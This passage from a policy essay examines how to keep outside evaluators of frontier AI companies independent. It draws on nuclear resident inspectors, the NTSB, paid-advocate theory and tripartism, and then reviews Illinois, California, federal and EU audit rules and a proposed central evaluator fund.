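Since 1978 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has stationed *resident inspectors* at nuclear plants. They work at the plant every day and live nearby, which makes them a close government equivalent of embedded evaluators. Congress worried early on that inspectors might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff (NRC 1999). The NRC responded in part by limiting how long an inspector could stay at a plant.

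The NRC originally limited resident inspectors to five years at a plant. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the limit in *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983). It found that an inspector needs one to two years to get to know a plant, which is 20% to 40% of a five-year posting. Inspectors also stood to lose an average of $7,700 when they moved, and many might have resigned instead. The NRC thought inspectors had generally stayed objective, but it had few ways of measuring this. GAO recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, and find other ways to check objectivity.

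The NRC has lengthened the limit, mostly because it couldn't fill the posts. NRC (1997) reported that inspectors had become less experienced and that more of them had left in each of the previous four years. NRC (1998) allowed seven-year postings for budget reasons. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised the limit to ten years because of "continued difficulty" in finding staff. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), Hanson voted for the change because he thought compulsory moves made the posts hard to fill.

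In 2024 the NRC also began to allow repeat postings at the same plant, even consecutive ones. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) looked into a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its owner, and then taken a post at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The posting broke no rule, but the NRC's guidance was inconsistent because it permitted repeat postings while keeping a limit meant to protect objectivity. In April 2026 the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, on its measure of inspectors' objectivity through diverse experience (NRC, 2026).

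Other agencies seem less worried. According to NRC's *Benchmarking*, the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites dropped its limits on the length of postings in 2022 because it considered keeping posts filled more important. The Energy Department's representatives often spend their whole careers at one facility. This is weak evidence that long postings are harmless, since people who had come to share the views of a site's managers probably wouldn't worry about long postings.

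After more than forty years, the drawbacks of rotation are well known, but almost no one has measured its benefits. The drawbacks could be smaller in AI because frontier models change every few months, so some of what a long-serving evaluator knows soon goes out of date. A company could host a team on two-year terms and replace half of it each year, so that half the team would always have at least a year's experience. But rotating evaluators between companies would make the companies more afraid that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals.

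Rotation also doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. These would weaken the temptation but also discourage people from becoming evaluators, especially young engineers who might want to work at a lab later.

### Accident investigators who can criticise the regulator

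When an aircraft crashes, the regulator that certified it may be partly to blame. The United States therefore leaves the investigation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither writes nor enforces aviation rules. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, which also contains the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A 1974 law made the board fully independent.

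A good investigation had already failed to prevent a crash. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA's head instead let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, deal with the door through voluntary notices to airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

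The 1974 law also required the transportation secretary to reply to the NTSB's recommendations. The secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will carry out a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for any refusal. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The NTSB then says whether it finds the reply acceptable.

The board has often used its freedom to criticise the FAA. In September 2019, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it questioned how manufacturers and the FAA had predicted pilots' reactions to several alarms at once, and sent the FAA seven recommendations. It can't force the FAA to agree. The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations, though some take years and the board may avoid making recommendations that have no chance of adoption. AI companies have no comparable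 duty to respond. The Belfer Center's researchers found a documented response to only a small share of significant findings, and nobody had to explain the lack of one for the rest.

Even the NTSB depends on the industry for expertise. It has only about 400 staff, so it invites manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts, then leaves them out of the final analysis. A RAND study from around 2000 warned that these companies had a conflict of interest because they expected lawsuits over the accidents being investigated. But the NTSB can subpoena evidence and doesn't need a company's permission to investigate or publish. METR had no such powers when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

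An AI accident board would also be useful when the tester is involved in the incident. Anthropic and the UK institute each published an account of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and each had reason to present its own part favorably. An investigator with no role in building or testing the model could have judged both.

Written replies are also better than private ones. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes a meeting in August 2019 at which industry representatives asked NRC managers to halt experiments on a type of electrical explosion in nuclear plants. A manager stopped the experiments that day. The NRC later ran them again with essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The manager agreed with the industry's concerns about the procedures, perhaps sincerely. But the managers had not announced the meeting or documented it properly, so outsiders couldn't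 judge the request or answer it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a formal process for AI companies to reply to evaluators' findings. A company would either fix a fault or give reasons for disputing the finding, and the evaluator would test any fix. A separate panel would examine technical disputes, and unresolved problems would stay in the record. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence an auditor's conclusions.

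### Paid advocates

Courts let each side search for its own evidence and attack the other's, instead of relying on one neutral investigator. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed why this can be cheaper than paying one person to search for evidence on both sides.

Suppose a government will keep its standard safeguards on an AI model unless it finds a reason to change them. Some evidence would justify stricter safeguards, and other evidence would justify looser ones. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the standard safeguards stay. The government can't see how hard a reviewer searches, so it can base the reviewer's pay only on its final decision. In a simplified version of their model, a search for either kind of evidence costs K and succeeds with probability x.

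A single reviewer who searches for one kind changes the decision with probability x. A reviewer who searches for both changes it with probability 2x(1 − x), because finding both leaves the decision where it was. The second search adds only x(1 − 2x), so the reviewer will bother with it only if the payment w for a changed decision satisfies

w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x))

With x at 0.4, the second search raises the chance of a changed decision only from 40% to 48%. If each search costs $10,000, the payment w has to be $125,000, so the government pays an average of $60,000 for $20,000 of work. If x is 0.5 or more, no payment of this kind is enough, because the second discovery would spoil the first at least as often as it helped.

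Using two advocates avoids the problem. Each searches for one kind of evidence and is paid only if the decision goes the way that evidence points, which happens 24% of the time. Each therefore needs a prize of about $41,700 to earn $10,000 on average, and the government pays an average of $20,000 for both searches.

The argument depends on both advocates being able to find evidence equally easily, and in AI they can't. The company has nearly all the evidence, and it already acts as an advocate when it writes a risk report. Its opponents mostly work from public documents, without pay. An advocate also has a reason to hide whatever helps the other side, and an opponent without access won't find it.

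AI developers could try giving a funded opponent the same access as METR and asking it to make the strongest honest case against a release. Unlike the devil's advocates in the groupthink experiments, the opponent could bring new evidence as well as arguments. But paying it a bonus for every blocked release would encourage exaggeration. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which makes sense for evaluators who are supposed to be neutral. A paid opponent would need a clear label so that readers didn't mistake its case for a balanced verdict.

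### A seat for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1991) proposed *tripartism*, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, have a seat in their negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. A company would have to win over both the regulator and the group. Groups could compete for the seat, so one that had become too friendly with the company could lose it.

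Ayres and Braithwaite also saw the main danger, that a zealous group might block compromises that would leave everyone better off. Regulators often get more from companies by cooperating with them than by punishing every fault.

Their case is mostly theoretical, but American workplaces offer some evidence. Workers' representatives are allowed to accompany federal safety inspectors. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionised workplaces got more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties than non-union ones. A third party with access seems to make enforcement stricter, though unions may also be more common in workplaces that need stricter enforcement.

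For AI, it would be hard to agree on who gets the seat. The Future of Life Institute cares most about catastrophe and the Center for Democracy and Technology about present harms, and each might neglect the other's concerns. Employees are another possible third party, as in Weil's study. Illinois's new law gives them a small part of this role. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous channel for staff concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Employees can therefore report concerns but have no say in how the developer responds.

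### Who chooses the evaluator under the new AI laws

The same Illinois law, SB 315, is also the only American state law that requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that auditors must examine a developer's internal controls and identify any material departures from the law. The developer must show them unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

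SB 315 has some protection against conflicts of interest. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also describes no requirement to make the full audit public, only a "high-level summary" that the developer publishes within 30 days, so an auditor's frank criticism could be reduced to a sentence.

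Under California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency can designate organisations as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to submit to evaluation. Designation could help readers recognise a competent evaluator, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient designated evaluator.

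Connecticut's pilot programme may give companies more reason to shop for a favourable review, because the review could help them in court. The state can approve up to five verifiers, and Kalkar and colleagues report that companies can use verification by an approved verifier as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, but they choose the evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 working days. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission the stronger power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

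Two federal proposals from 2026 would license evaluators nationally, though neither is law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would require evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre to audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties backed in July, would also require assessments twice a year by evaluators licensed by the department. If the department could revoke an evaluator's licence, the evaluator might hesitate to embarrass a company that the president favours, since the centre's staff already report informally to the White House.

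The June draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would stop companies from using the courts to punish honest critics, but it would also protect careless evaluators. The protection could override some state laws.

Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill in October. As Kalkar and colleagues summarize it, the government could act on an evaluation only if the evaluator found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. Most of METR's criticisms of Anthropic would fall well below that level.

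### Proposals for a central fund

No enacted American law takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that would, in which companies pay compulsory fees into a fund and a separate administrator chooses evaluators, assigns them to companies and pays them as they finish each stage. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick its own. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

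Of the AI proposals, this one comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, because it combines outside assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks. It would rely more on competitive selection or rotation than on random draws. That makes sense when evaluators have different skills, but it gives the administrator a lot of power, and evaluators might learn to please the administrator instead of the company. The proposal includes published rules, fixed terms and yearly outside audits of the fund to limit this risk.

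One precedent that Kalkar and colleagues cite is the regulator that has inspected American audit firms since the reform of 2002. Compulsory fees on public companies and brokers fund its inspections, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The example therefore better supports a central fund that pays for back-checks than one that pays for every evaluation. Britain's financial regulator is a closer model, since it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

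*Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious about payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to companies paying their auditors, but doesn't recommend a specific one. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for favourable terms. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government backing that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would work under these rules and could gain business from them. Kalkar and colleagues also work for organisations involved in AI evaluation.

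### Whether strict rules make companies hide more

Companies may reveal less to a reviewer who can hurt them. Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against admitting a flawed experiment to METR if doing so could have led to a fine. Boeing's staff played down MCAS partly to avoid more certification work.

Aviation found a way to reduce this problem. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots to report their own mistakes in exchange for some protection from punishment, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes names before it shares them. It has since received roughly two million reports. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can name a cause without deciding who pays.

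For AI, this suggests separating the people who collect admissions from those who impose penalties. Staff could report near-misses to a body with no power to fine anyone, while a regulator kept the right to demand documents. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass a review by withholding information. But a company that expects trouble can still write less down, and rules about evaluators can't make up for the missing records.

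### Whether enough reviewers exist

Rules against conflicts of interest shrink a group of experts that is already small. Suppose 100 people are qualified to evaluate a frontier company. If 30 of them own shares in the industry or have a close relative who works in it, 70 are left. If half of those worked at a frontier company in the past two years, 35 are left, and if 20 of those are already working inside a rival, only 15 remain. In this invented example, several reasonable rules together exclude most of the qualified people and leave very few for a random draw.

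The NRC repeatedly relaxed its limit on postings because it couldn't find enough inspectors, and an AI regulator with the same shortage would probably do the same. The NRC also tried the better solution of accepting applicants with degrees in either the physical sciences or engineering. AI evaluators could similarly recruit from aviation safety, computer security and financial auditing, though these recruits would need time to learn how frontier models work.

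Strict rules could also apply only where they matter most. For example, a former Anthropic employee could explain the company's systems to an evaluation team without voting on its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors pool their skills through subcontracts and consortia, which would make it easier to separate these roles. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their fund on training and new entrants. Repeat checks need fewer people than full evaluations, so they may be the cheapest part of the Gujarat system to start with, but nobody has tested how well they work without the rest.

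| Rule | Weakness it addresses | Evidence | AI law or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assignment, pooled pay and back-checks | Evaluators need the company's money and repeat business | Strong for the whole package: about 80% fewer false reports in Gujarat | Kalkar and colleagues propose a version; no enacted American law has one |
| No shared financial interests or pay that depends on results | Companies can buy a verdict | Sponsored medical studies favour sponsors, but this rule alone is untested | Illinois's SB 315 |
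| Limits on how long a reviewer stays | Reviewers grow close to company staff | Costs well documented, benefits hardly measured | None of the laws or proposals discussed here |
| Cooling-off periods | Reviewers hope for a job at the company | Studies of job moves give mixed results | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Separate accident investigator | Overseers judge their own failures | Long record in aviation, no controlled test | None of the laws or proposals discussed here |
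| Written reply to findings | Companies or regulators ignore criticism | Recipients adopt most NTSB recommendations, but perhaps not because of the reply | Kalkar and colleagues |
| Paid advocates | Nobody searches hard for the other side's evidence | Theory | None of the laws or proposals discussed here |
| Seat for a third party | A company wins over its regulator | Theory, and stricter inspections at unionised workplaces | Illinois's staff reporting channel is a weak version |
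| State licence or designation | Evaluators lack skill or independence | Little so far | California's SB 813 and the federal proposals |
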